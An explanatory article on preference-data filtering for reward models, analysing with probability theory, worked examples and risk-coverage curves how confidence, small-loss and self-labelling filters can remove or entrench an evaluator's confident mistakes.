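# Does filtering feedback data by confidence hide the cases where the evaluator is wrong?

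## How feedback data is filtered, and what it means for the evaluator to be wrong

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on comparisons. A person or another model looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and many thousands of these marks shape what the language model learns to write. Because some marks are wrong, developers often run the comparisons through an automatic evaluator before training and discard those where the evaluator is unsure or disagrees with the mark. This is called data cleaning, or filtering. But evaluators also make mistakes, and a comparison that exposes an evaluator's mistake can look exactly like a comparison with a wrong mark.

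### From a pair of answers to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. The better answer is usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to start from a language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and fit the resulting model to the labels.

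The formula that connects scores to labels comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of 2 points gives 88 percent, and a lead of 5 points gives 99.3 percent.

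Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels probable, by minimizing a loss that for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2. Each pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives to the label being wrong. A pair whose label the model already predicts with confidence therefore has little effect, while one whose label strongly contradicts the model has nearly the maximum effect. A filter that removes contradicting pairs removes the ones that would change the model most.

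Feedback data can improve a language model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Wang and colleagues describe a version that also subtracts a penalty when the language model drifts far from its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it trained on. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A reference copy of the model limits the drift. Some models are trained using DPO without reinforcement learning, including the family of Japanese and English models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). An evaluator may still be used to select the pairs for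 DPO, so its mistakes can still affect the language model.

### Why developers filter

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy preference pairs at 20 to 40 percent, where "noisy" means that the label contradicts a reference, such as a domain expert's preference. In the figures gathered there, crowd workers' labels were noisy on 19 to 37 percent of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Reward models did no better, with noise rates of 21 to 27 percent on a summarisation task and about 35 percent on a set of web-based questions and answers. Agreement between people is also modest. Wang and colleagues cite rates of 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73 percent among OpenAI's labellers.

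Discarding doubtful pairs has not always helped, even though numbers like these make it seem sensible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports an observation from 2020 that leaving out low-confidence samples generally did not help reward models.

Disagreement is also different from error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds diverging preferences on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with several judgments each, and many of those could be matters of taste. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny,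 but the team dropped the slight preferences because of this result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that inconsistency is biased in a particular direction, so it does not just average out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Some estimates of label noise depend on an evaluator's own predictions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that clash with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4 and 47.8 percent of the labels. The high figure might mean that the labels were bad or that the model predicted them poorly, and the percentage alone can't distinguish the two. Agreement statistics have a similar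 weakness when the data has been filtered for agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and ultimately excluded about half of all annotations. Its agreement statistic, on which 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Part of that rise reflects real quality control, but part must come from keeping the annotations that already agreed.

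So to say that the evaluator is wrong, we need a reference outside both the evaluator and the disputed label, either an expert's considered view or a checkable fact. In experiments, researchers often substitute a separate reward model, which they treat as the truth and call the gold reward model.

### Three ways to filter

The evaluator may be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or the model being trained. Its margin on a pair is the difference between its scores for the two answers, and a large margin in either direction means high confidence. If the margin is calculated as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, a negative margin means the evaluator gave a higher score to the answer the annotator rejected.

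Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human-labelled dialogues, and averaged their margins. For a prompt asking for help with a running routine, where both answers only ask the user what kind, the average margin was 0.0027. For a prompt asking for a singer's home address, where the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one supplies an address, it was 9.16. For "How do you study for a test efficiently?", it was −5.86, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 99.7 percent confidence in the answer the annotator rejected. About a quarter of the training pairs had negative margins, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

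A **confidence filter** keeps the pairs with large margins, regardless of their labels. Gao and colleagues set a threshold on the Bradley-Terry probability. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair, and raising it removes the pairs with the smallest margins first.

A **small-loss filter** compares each label with the evaluator's prediction and drops the pairs where the two disagree most. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) benchmarks thirteen cleaning methods, including several of this type. One trains reward models on the dataset, sorts the pairs by margin and removes the lowest 10 to 40 percent. Others take a vote among six public reward models or ask a language model. *FinTrace* (2026), which trains models for financial tasks, assumes that a reference solution beats the model's own attempt and keeps only the pairs where a judge model agrees. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues,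 2025) cuts 40 million pairs to 26 million. Instead of immediately deleting a pair that contradicts the reward model, its pipeline first gets another opinion from a group of language models, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

A **self-labelling filter** needs no outside label. The evaluator scores both answers in a pair, and the filter labels the higher-scoring one "chosen" and keeps the pair if the gap between the scores is wide enough. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from one point to five shrank the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The same idea works on single answers. For the first stage of LLM-jp-4's instruction training, the model gpt-oss-120b wrote answers and then graded them, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes keeping only those with full marks on all five scales.

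The pair about studying for a test meets a different fate under each rule.

| Filter | What happens to the pair | If the annotator was wrong | If the evaluator was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Stays, with the annotator's label | A bad label stays in | The correction stays in |
| Small-loss | Goes | A bad label goes | The correction goes |
| Self-labelling | Stays, with the label reversed | The new label is right | The evaluator's error becomes training data |

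Wang and colleagues class this pair as mislabelled, and they may well be right, but the margin can't show whether they are because it is −5.86 in either case. The rows differ in whether the filter looks at the label at all, and in whether the label comes from outside or from the evaluator. Some methods fit more than one row. For example, Yeh and Li also test variants that flip a suspicious label instead of deleting the pair, which amounts to self-labelling only the contested part of the data.

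A filter can also favour disagreement between the evaluator and the label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) filters its artificially generated pairs this way, keeping a pair only if the baseline reward model's probability differs from the label by more than 0.2. This removes pairs the baseline confidently gets right and keeps those it gets wrong or gets right with less confidence, which would include the study pair.

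### Unsure mistakes, confident mistakes and blind spots

The running-routine pair has a margin of 0.0027, so the formula gives the chosen answer a probability of 50.07 percent. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the evaluator would count as wrong, but it would have been almost undecided. In a confident mistake, the evaluator gives the worse answer a high probability, such as 99 percent. If an evaluator's percentages were accurate, only about one in a hundred of its judgments at that level would be wrong, but nothing in the training recipe guarantees that the percentages are accurate.

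One confident mistake may not matter much, because thousands of other pairs pull the scores in the right direction. Confident mistakes matter more when they share a cause. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a 15 percent tip on a $40 bill. One answer just says $6, and the other takes several paragraphs to reach $8. An evaluator that gives extra points for length scores the long answer 4 points higher, which means 98 percent confidence, and it keeps making the same mistake on other sums. This is a blind spot, a kind of input on which the evaluator consistently makes confident mistakes. If an annotator checks the arithmetic and picks $6, the pair has a loss of about 4, but an annotator who clicks the wrong button on an easy question can produce the same loss.

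A blind spot like this one can start in the labels. Random label noise puts wrong labels on pairs by chance, so a network has no consistent pattern to learn from it. When the noise is systematic, the errors depend on content, so similar pairs get similar wrong labels and a network can learn the errors as if they were a rule. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, which lets reward models pick up length as a proxy for quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

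Measured blind spots can be large. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on human votes from a public chatbot arena, using pairs selected so that style and preference conflict. Four of the five agreed with the human choice on only 20 to 36 percent of the pairs. Random guessing would agree on about 50 percent, so these models were systematically following something other than human preference. Accuracy alone doesn't show how wide the margins were, so some of these errors may have been low-confidence ones. The effect carries over into training. When Liu and colleagues trained a small language model against one of these reward models, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while its quality, graded by another model, went from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

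An evaluator's bias can reverse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a padded right answer. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, penalised padding so heavily that a concise wrong answer could score higher than a long right one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt.

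### Removing the evidence and repeating the error

Whether filtering hides the evaluator's mistakes involves two separate questions. One is whether the filter removes evidence against the evaluator from the data. It can do so only if that evidence exists. If the annotators share the evaluator's bias toward long answers, none of them marked the $6 answer as better, so there is no such label for the filter to remove.

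The other question is whether the next evaluator, which developers train on the filtered data, makes the same mistake. It might not, even with every tip calculation removed, if it learns from other pairs that correct sums beat incorrect ones. It might also repeat the mistake even if the filter removes none of the evidence, if for every pair that favours the short correct answer there are forty that favour the longer one.

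## What probability theory says each filter removes

We can answer part of the question with algebra alone. If we know how often a filter keeps each kind of label, we can calculate the mix of labels the next model will learn from.

### Selecting on inputs and selecting on labels

Let x be a prompt with two answers, A and B, and let the label y be 1 if the annotator marks A as better and 0 if the annotator marks B as better. Most pairs get only one label, so x is easier to think of as a narrow kind of pair, such as tip questions with a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Then p = P(y = 1 | x) is the share of labels for that kind of pair that favour A.

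Statisticians use the term "sample selection bias" for what goes wrong when a dataset contains an unrepresentative part of the cases it should. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, separates selection that depends only on x from selection that depends on y. If it depends only on x, knowing that a pair survived tells us nothing more about its label, so

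P(y = 1 | x, kept) = P(y = 1 | x) = p

A confidence filter might keep every tip question and discard every poetry question, but if 90 percent of the tip labels favour the correct answer before filtering, about 90 percent still will afterwards.

Zadrozny's result doesn't help with the poetry questions, because it only covers inputs that have some chance of surviving the filter. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same two assumptions to rank language models from human votes. For a given prompt, whether a comparison gets a label can't depend on what the label would be, and every comparison must have some chance of getting one. A confidence filter with a hard threshold meets the first condition but fails the second, because it leaves label frequencies unchanged where the evaluator is confident and removes every label where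 it is unsure.

Selection on inputs can still hurt some learning methods. Zadrozny trained several on the public Adult dataset, using samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people. For logistic regression, the harm from the skewed sample shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats the features as independent of each other, the error rate rose with more data. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, so the harm should shrink with more data there too, provided the reward model is flexible enough to fit the true frequencies.

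Labels can also leak into a confidence filter. If the evaluator trained on the same pairs it scores, as Wang and colleagues' ten reward models did, training has already moved each pair's margin toward its label. When the evaluator would otherwise be confidently wrong, a correct label lowers its confidence and might push the pair below the threshold, while a label that repeats the mistake raises its confidence and might keep the pair above it. Scoring each pair with an evaluator trained on other pairs avoids this.

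Selection on labels does more damage. *Binary classification under sample selection bias* (Hein, 2008) gives the example of an income survey that richer people tend not to answer. Even among people with the same job and age, the average income of those who answer is too low, and sending out more questionnaires doesn't correct it.

To see how large the effect is, let k1 be the chance that the filter keeps a pair of kind x with label 1, and k0 the chance that it keeps one with label 0. Of all the pairs of this kind, a share p·k1 have label 1 and survive, and a share (1 − p)·k0 have label 0 and survive. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

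P(y = 1 | x, kept) = p·k1 / (p·k1 + (1 − p)·k0)

If k1 equals k0, they cancel and leave p, which is the confidence filter again.

In the tip question, answer A is the correct $6, and the evaluator confidently prefers the long answer. Suppose 90 percent of annotators pick A (p = 0.9). If a small-loss filter discards 80 percent of the labels that contradict the evaluator and keeps all the others (k1 = 0.2, k0 = 1), the share of kept labels for A drops from 90 to 64 percent. If it discards 90 percent of them, the share drops to 47 percent, and most kept labels are for the wrong answer. The majority flips when k1/k0 falls below (1 − p)/p, which is one ninth here.

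So a filter can remove many corrections before the best guess changes. Hein proves a general version of this and notes that the best guess from filtered data can be right even where the frequencies are wrong. Reward models get only part of this benefit, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, not just their order. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of label and selection bias, gives a formula in which selection multiplies the odds of label 1 by k1/k0. A Bradley-Terry margin is the logarithm of those odds, so in a reward model that fits the kept labels exactly, the filter adds ln(k1/k0) to the margin. Discarding 80 percent of the contradictions lowers the correct tip's margin by 1.6 points, from 2.2 to 0.6.

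In the extreme case, the filter keeps only labels that agree with the evaluator, so k1 = 0 and the formula gives 0 for any p below 1. A question on which 90 percent of annotators corrected the evaluator then leaves the same labels as one on which 10 percent did. Hein notes that in this case nothing about the original frequencies can be inferred from the kept ones.

The number of discarded pairs can still point to the evaluator's errors. If one label in ten is wrong, the filter discards 90 percent of the tip questions and only 10 percent of the questions that the evaluator gets right. A developer who tracked discard rates by topic could notice the difference, although unusually bad labels on one topic would produce the same pattern. The kept pairs, which the model trains on, don't contain this information.

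Developers can undo selection if they plan for it. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) describes how to do this by weighting each surviving example in inverse proportion to its chance of surviving. The method also works for selection on labels, but only if every labelled example has a nonzero chance of surviving. For example, a filter could keep a random 5 percent of the contradictions and give each a weight of 20, which would restore the original frequencies on average, with more statistical noise. It would also restore the label errors, so this is more useful for checking the evaluator than for cleaning the data.

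### A worked example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 pairs. It is confident on 7,000 of them and gets 350 (5 percent) wrong. It is unsure on the other 3,000 and gets 1,050 (35 percent) wrong, so its confidence is a decent guide to its accuracy. Outside labels are wrong on a random 10 percent of the pairs. These numbers are invented, and 10 percent is lower than the 20 to 40 percent that Gao and colleagues report for real preference data.

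The confidence filter keeps the 7,000 confident pairs with their outside labels. These include all 350 confident mistakes, 315 of which have a label that corrects the evaluator. The filter does lose three quarters of all the corrections in the data, because the 3,000 discarded pairs include 945 labels that correct low-confidence mistakes. But the small margins on those pairs already show where the evaluator is unreliable.

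A confident contradiction is a pair on which the evaluator is confident and the label disagrees. A small-loss filter that drops all of them removes 980 pairs. The evaluator is right on 6,650 of the confident pairs, and 665 of those have a wrong label. It is wrong on the other 350, and 315 of those have a right label. So about two thirds of the removed pairs have a wrong label, but the other third are the dataset's only corrections of the evaluator's confident mistakes. The filter leaves 35 of the 350 confident mistakes, all of them pairs where the annotator made the same mistake as the evaluator.

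The self-labelling filter keeps the 7,000 pairs on which the evaluator is confident and replaces their labels with the evaluator's own. Five percent of these labels are wrong, half the error rate of the outside labels, but all 350 wrong labels are mistakes the evaluator made with confidence.

| Data | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Confident mistakes with a correcting label | Confident mistakes with a repeating label |
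|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 315 | 35 |
| Confidence filter | 7,000 | 700 (10%) | 315 | 35 |
| Small-loss filter | 9,020 | 335 (3.7%) | 0 | 35 |
| Self-labelling filter | 7,000 | 350 (5%) | 0 | 350 |

The small-loss filter leaves the smallest overall share of wrong labels, the usual measure of clean data. The confidence filter ranks last on that measure, but it is the only one of the three that keeps any evidence against the evaluator's confident mistakes.

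How much of the small-loss filter's discard pile consists of corrections depends on two error rates. If the evaluator is wrong on a share e of its confident pairs and the labels are wrong on a share n, the corrections make up

e(1 − n) / (e(1 − n) + (1 − e)n)

of the confident contradictions. With e at 5 percent and n at 10 percent, this is 32 percent. If 25 percent of the labels were wrong it would be 14 percent, and the filter would look like a good deal. With carefully checked labels, wrong only 2 percent of the time, it would be 72 percent, and most of what the filter removed would be right. So a small-loss filter makes the least sense on the best labels.

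Models tolerate random errors in the outside labels fairly well. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that the true rule still fits the noisy labels best on average if errors depend only on the true class and correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong label within every class. They also use this result to explain why small-loss selection can work. A real network with limited data can memorise some of the errors instead, but most of the labels on the 350 confident mistakes are still correct, with 315 right and 35 wrong. The small-loss filter keeps only the 35 wrong ones. It makes the dataset cleaner overall, but it turns random label noise on these pairs into systematic label noise.

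Reward models readily learn systematic noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which a shift in annotators' judgments moves the preference probability on a pair from 0.50 to 0.53. A Bradley-Terry model that fits both probabilities exactly turns this shift into a reward difference of about 0.12 points. Evidence from other kinds of supervised learning suggests that more data doesn't reliably stop such a bias from growing.

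All of this assumes that the annotators' errors are independent of the evaluator's. If annotators also wrongly preferred the longer answer in 60 percent of the 350 confident mistakes, only 140 labels would correct the evaluator and 210 would repeat its mistake. The small-loss filter would still remove the 140, but a model trained on all 350 labels would probably still learn to prefer the longer answer.

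### When a model can correct labels it never sees corrected

The selection formula describes the labels for one kind of pair, but a model learns from all kinds at once, so it might get tip questions right even if every tip label it trains on is wrong. This is the best reason to think filtering does less harm than the table suggests, and there are theorems about when it happens.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies self-training, in which a new model learns from labels that an earlier model wrote. In its argument, two inputs are neighbours if small changes to each, such as slightly cropping an image or perhaps lightly rewording a text, can produce the same result. A set of inputs "expands" by a factor c if, within its true class, the set and all its neighbours together have at least c times the probability of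 the set alone.

Wei and colleagues assume that the earlier model is wrong on less than a third of each class, and that every set up to the size of its worst class error expands by a factor greater than 3. They also assume that inputs from different classes are rarely neighbours. The new model has to fit the earlier model's labels while giving neighbouring inputs the same answer. Under these assumptions its error rate satisfies

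new error ≤ (2 / (c − 1)) × old error + (2c / (c − 1)) × μ

where μ bounds the share of inputs that a small change could carry across a class boundary. (The c in the formula is capped at one divided by the worst class error.) With c = 6 and μ close to zero, the new error is at most 40 percent of the old one. Labels that are 5 percent wrong, as in the self-labelled data above, would give a model that is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. At c = 3 the first term equals the old error, and the guarantee is no longer worth anything.

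The proof is mostly a counting argument. Suppose the new model copies the earlier model's mistakes on a set V that makes up 5 percent of the data. Because it gives neighbours the same answer, it must also be wrong on V's neighbours. If V expands by a factor of 4, V and its neighbours cover at least 20 percent of the data. If the neighbours outside V all have correct labels, a model that copies the mistakes disagrees with the labels on at least 15 percent of the data. A model that gets V right disagrees only with the wrong labels on V, which are 5 percent of the data, so it fits the labels better.

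This result is relevant to the worry about filtering because it shows mistakes being corrected without outside labels. But it requires every mistaken set to have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours, and a blind spot is a set that lacks them. Suppose the 350 confident mistakes are all on questions that pair a long wrong answer with a short right one. Changing the bill from $40 to $60, or rewording the question, gives another pair of the same kind, with the same mistake. The blind spot's neighbours are all inside it, so c is 1. A model that copies the mistake treats neighbours alike and matches every label, while a model that gets the sums right differs from 350 of them, so the copying model scores better on this objective.

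If the same 350 mistakes were scattered among easy pairs that the evaluator gets right, the theorem could apply, so the error rate alone doesn't determine whether a model can recover. It also matters which changes count as small. If cutting the long answer down to one line counted, it would connect the blind spot to pairs of short answers, which the evaluator may judge well. Wei and colleagues note that stronger alterations of the data enlarge the neighbourhoods and so improve the bound. But someone has to think of the right alteration, which is difficult when nobody knows about the blind spot. Their guarantee also requires the model to treat neighbours alike, and the standard reward-model loss has no term that enforces this.

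Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, get closer to filtering, because their "teacher" can decline to label an input, much as a filter discards it. They distinguish two things a student model might do. It might correct some of the teacher's wrong labels, and it might do well on inputs that the teacher left out. They also relax the demand for consistency, so that the student only has to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. For a student that gives every neighbour the same answer, their bound on labelled inputs of a given class simplifies to

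student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate on that class, and c measures how well the correctly labelled inputs connect to the mislabelled ones through neighbours. If they don't connect at all, c is 0 and the bound is the disagreement plus the teacher's error, which holds for any student. The bound for inputs the teacher left out requires similar connections to the labelled ones.

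Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model, and paraphrases count as neighbours. On negative reviews that the teacher labelled, the teacher was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student 4 percent, in the worst of five runs. On positive ones, the teacher was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student failed to correct the teacher on the class with weaker connections. This fits the theory, though it covers only two classes on one dataset. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled,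 with error rates of 16 and 29 percent.

That last result favours the confidence filter, since a model may do reasonably well on the kinds of pair the filter drops, though it may do less well if the filter is strict. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering by confidence improves the labels but removes hard questions that a student model needs to generalise this way.

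Whether a student corrects its teacher's mistakes depends as much on the student as on the data. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match the teacher's labels perfectly and learn nothing else. A student corrects the teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making others. An evaluator's preference for long answers is unlikely to be corrected this way, because a reward model can very easily learn to favor length.

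Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study teachers that learned this kind of shortcut because one group of examples was rare in their training data. In their theory, a student with enough teacher-written labels always improves on the teacher if that group is equally rare in the student's data, and the improvement shrinks as the group's shares in the two datasets move apart. A filter that drops more of one group than another could create such a difference. But their remedy for failures, retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, is also a kind of confidence filter, so selecting by confidence does not always make shortcuts worse.

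In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), Li and Cai work out exactly how the outcome depends on the student in a simpler setting, with squared errors and a linear student. The student learns the supervisors' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error. If the next evaluator has the same architecture and starting point as the one that did the filtering, it can presumably represent the same mistakes.

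Li and Cai also show that you can't tell from unlabelled data which case applies. They construct two worlds in which each supervisor's predictions are the same in one world as in the other, but a student trained on the first supervisor improves on it in one world and does worse in the other. Any method without clean labels has at least a 50 percent chance of getting this wrong in one of the two worlds. Comparing the supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because disagreement only exposes errors they don't share. Mixing in more biased data doesn't generally solve it either, according to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), because a combination of two biased sources usually fails to converge on the truth.

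Clean labels do solve the problem, and it may not take many. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed to choose how much to trust each supervisor depends on how many supervisors there are, and doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. But a developer who ran those clean labels through a small-loss filter first would lose the ones that contradict a confident evaluator.

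## Risk-coverage analysis: how many mistakes remain at high confidence

Most of the harm from a small-loss filter comes from the evaluator's confident mistakes, so the amount of harm depends on how many of these it makes. The 10,000-pair example assumed 350. For a real evaluator, we have to count them, usually by drawing a risk-coverage curve.

### Drawing the curve

A selective classifier is a model that answers only when the confidence score for its prediction reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. An evaluator followed by a confidence filter is a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of pairs the filter keeps, and its selective risk is how often the evaluator prefers the worse answer on those pairs.

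To draw the curve, take n pairs for which we know the better answer, sort them from most to least confident, and calculate the error rate among the top k for every k:

R(k/n) = (mistakes among the k most confident pairs) / k

The right-hand end of the curve, at full coverage, is the ordinary error rate. If confidence is informative, the curve falls as coverage shrinks. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of R over all n points, and lower is better.

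Suppose an evaluator judges four pairs and gets one wrong. If the mistake is on the pair it is least sure about, R takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If the mistake is on the pair it is most sure about, the values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. The error rate is 25 percent in both cases. In general, a mistake on the k-th most confident of n judgments adds 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n to the sum of the R values, so confident mistakes raise the AURC much more than unsure ones. These sums are why the closed formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) contains harmonic numbers.

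The idea predates deep learning by decades. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) as early work on the best rule for declining to answer. It takes the practice of tracing the whole curve from *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to neural networks, using the network's own output probability as the confidence score, and showed how to choose a threshold that guarantees a given risk.

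### What a falling curve leaves open

A falling curve shows that mistakes are rarer at high confidence than at low confidence. It doesn't show that most mistakes are at low confidence. For that we need a different ratio:

share of all mistakes above the threshold = coverage × selective risk / overall error rate

In the 10,000-pair example, keeping the most confident 70 percent of pairs cuts the error rate from 14 to 5 percent, but a quarter of all the mistakes remain in the filtered data.

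Keeping only the most confident answers doesn't always lower the error rate. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) measured how well language models' confidence predicts whether their answers are right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 92.7 percent on all questions to 98.7 percent on the most confident 30 percent, so that group contained only about 5 percent of its mistakes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the curve was flat. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from 85.3 percent overall to 55.1 percent at 30 percent coverage and 11.3 percent at 10 percent coverage. By the formula above, its most confident tenth contained about 60 percent of its mistakes. These models were answering questions, which isn't the same as judging answers, but nobody could have told the three cases apart without labels showing which answers were right.

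A risk-coverage curve also applies only to the data it was measured on. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested a model on several benchmarks about what other people know and believe. On two benchmarks, its error rates were almost the same, at 40.0 and 40.9 percent. Keeping the more confident half of the answers cut the error rate to 23.3 percent on one but only to 35.3 percent on the other. So a confidence threshold that removes many errors on summaries may remove very few on arithmetic.

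A strict filter operates at the far left of the curve, where there is the least evidence. On another benchmark in *Jev-ToM*, the model gave 33 answers with a probability of at least 0.90, and all 33 were right. But a model with a true error rate of 9 percent would also get all 33 right about one time in twenty. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike of errors among the most confident answers of Qwen2.5-72B on all five of its datasets. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations gave a smooth curve instead, but it needed separate training on labelled mistakes for each model and task.

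Eusebi and colleagues also point out that accurate percentages don't guarantee a useful curve. If an evaluator is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence on every pair, its percentages are accurate, but no threshold can separate its correct judgments from its mistakes. Inaccurate percentages can still produce a useful curve, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. An evaluator that reports 99 percent confidence when it should report 85 may still rank its judgments well.

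The curve counts mistakes against labels, so errors in the labels distort it. If the annotators share the evaluator's bias, the mistakes it causes count as correct answers. If the labels contain random errors, many of the apparent mistakes at high confidence may be correct answers. Jones and colleagues found this second problem in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy on two kinds of pair dropped at very high confidence, so they read the 20 most confident examples and found that 17 had wrong labels. This supports small-loss filters, since most of those labels should have been removed. But the sample is only 20 examples, and people had to read them to find the errors.

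### The average can improve while one group gets worse

The main reason not to trust an average is that it can hide blind spots. Jones and colleagues chose five datasets in which some feature usually accompanies the label but doesn't determine it, so a model can use the feature as a shortcut. They divided each dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and feature. In CelebA, for example, most people with blond hair are women, and blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. They trained the models in the standard way, to be right on average, without giving them group information.

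| Dataset | Task | Possible shortcut | Accuracy on the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person's hair blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
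| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell for the worst group, so the more confident the model was about a photo in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. Even on MultiNLI, the most favourable case, the gap between groups grew. When the model answered only the half of all cases it was more confident about, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the second-worst.

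Jones and colleagues tested whether any filter would do this to a group whose accuracy was lower to begin with. For each threshold, they built a neutral comparison that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real filter, but draws them at random without regard to group. The real filters did substantially worse than this on the worst groups. Results were similar when confidence was measured by how much a network's output varies when parts of it switch off at random.

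Their explanation starts by giving each case's confidence a sign, positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. For a reward model, this signed confidence is half the better answer's score minus half the worse answer's. A threshold of τ removes everything between −τ and τ and leaves two tails, one of confident correct answers and one of confident mistakes. If F(z) is the share of cases with a signed confidence below z, the accuracy on what remains is

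A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The theorem covers symmetric distributions for which the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean, including the normal distribution and many others. For these distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50 percent, and falls steadily otherwise.

This happens because a bell curve thins out faster, in proportion, the further you go from its centre. If the centre is above zero, the mistakes are in the further tail, so raising the threshold removes a larger fraction of the remaining mistakes than of the remaining correct answers. If the centre is below zero, the correct answers are in the further tail and disappear faster.

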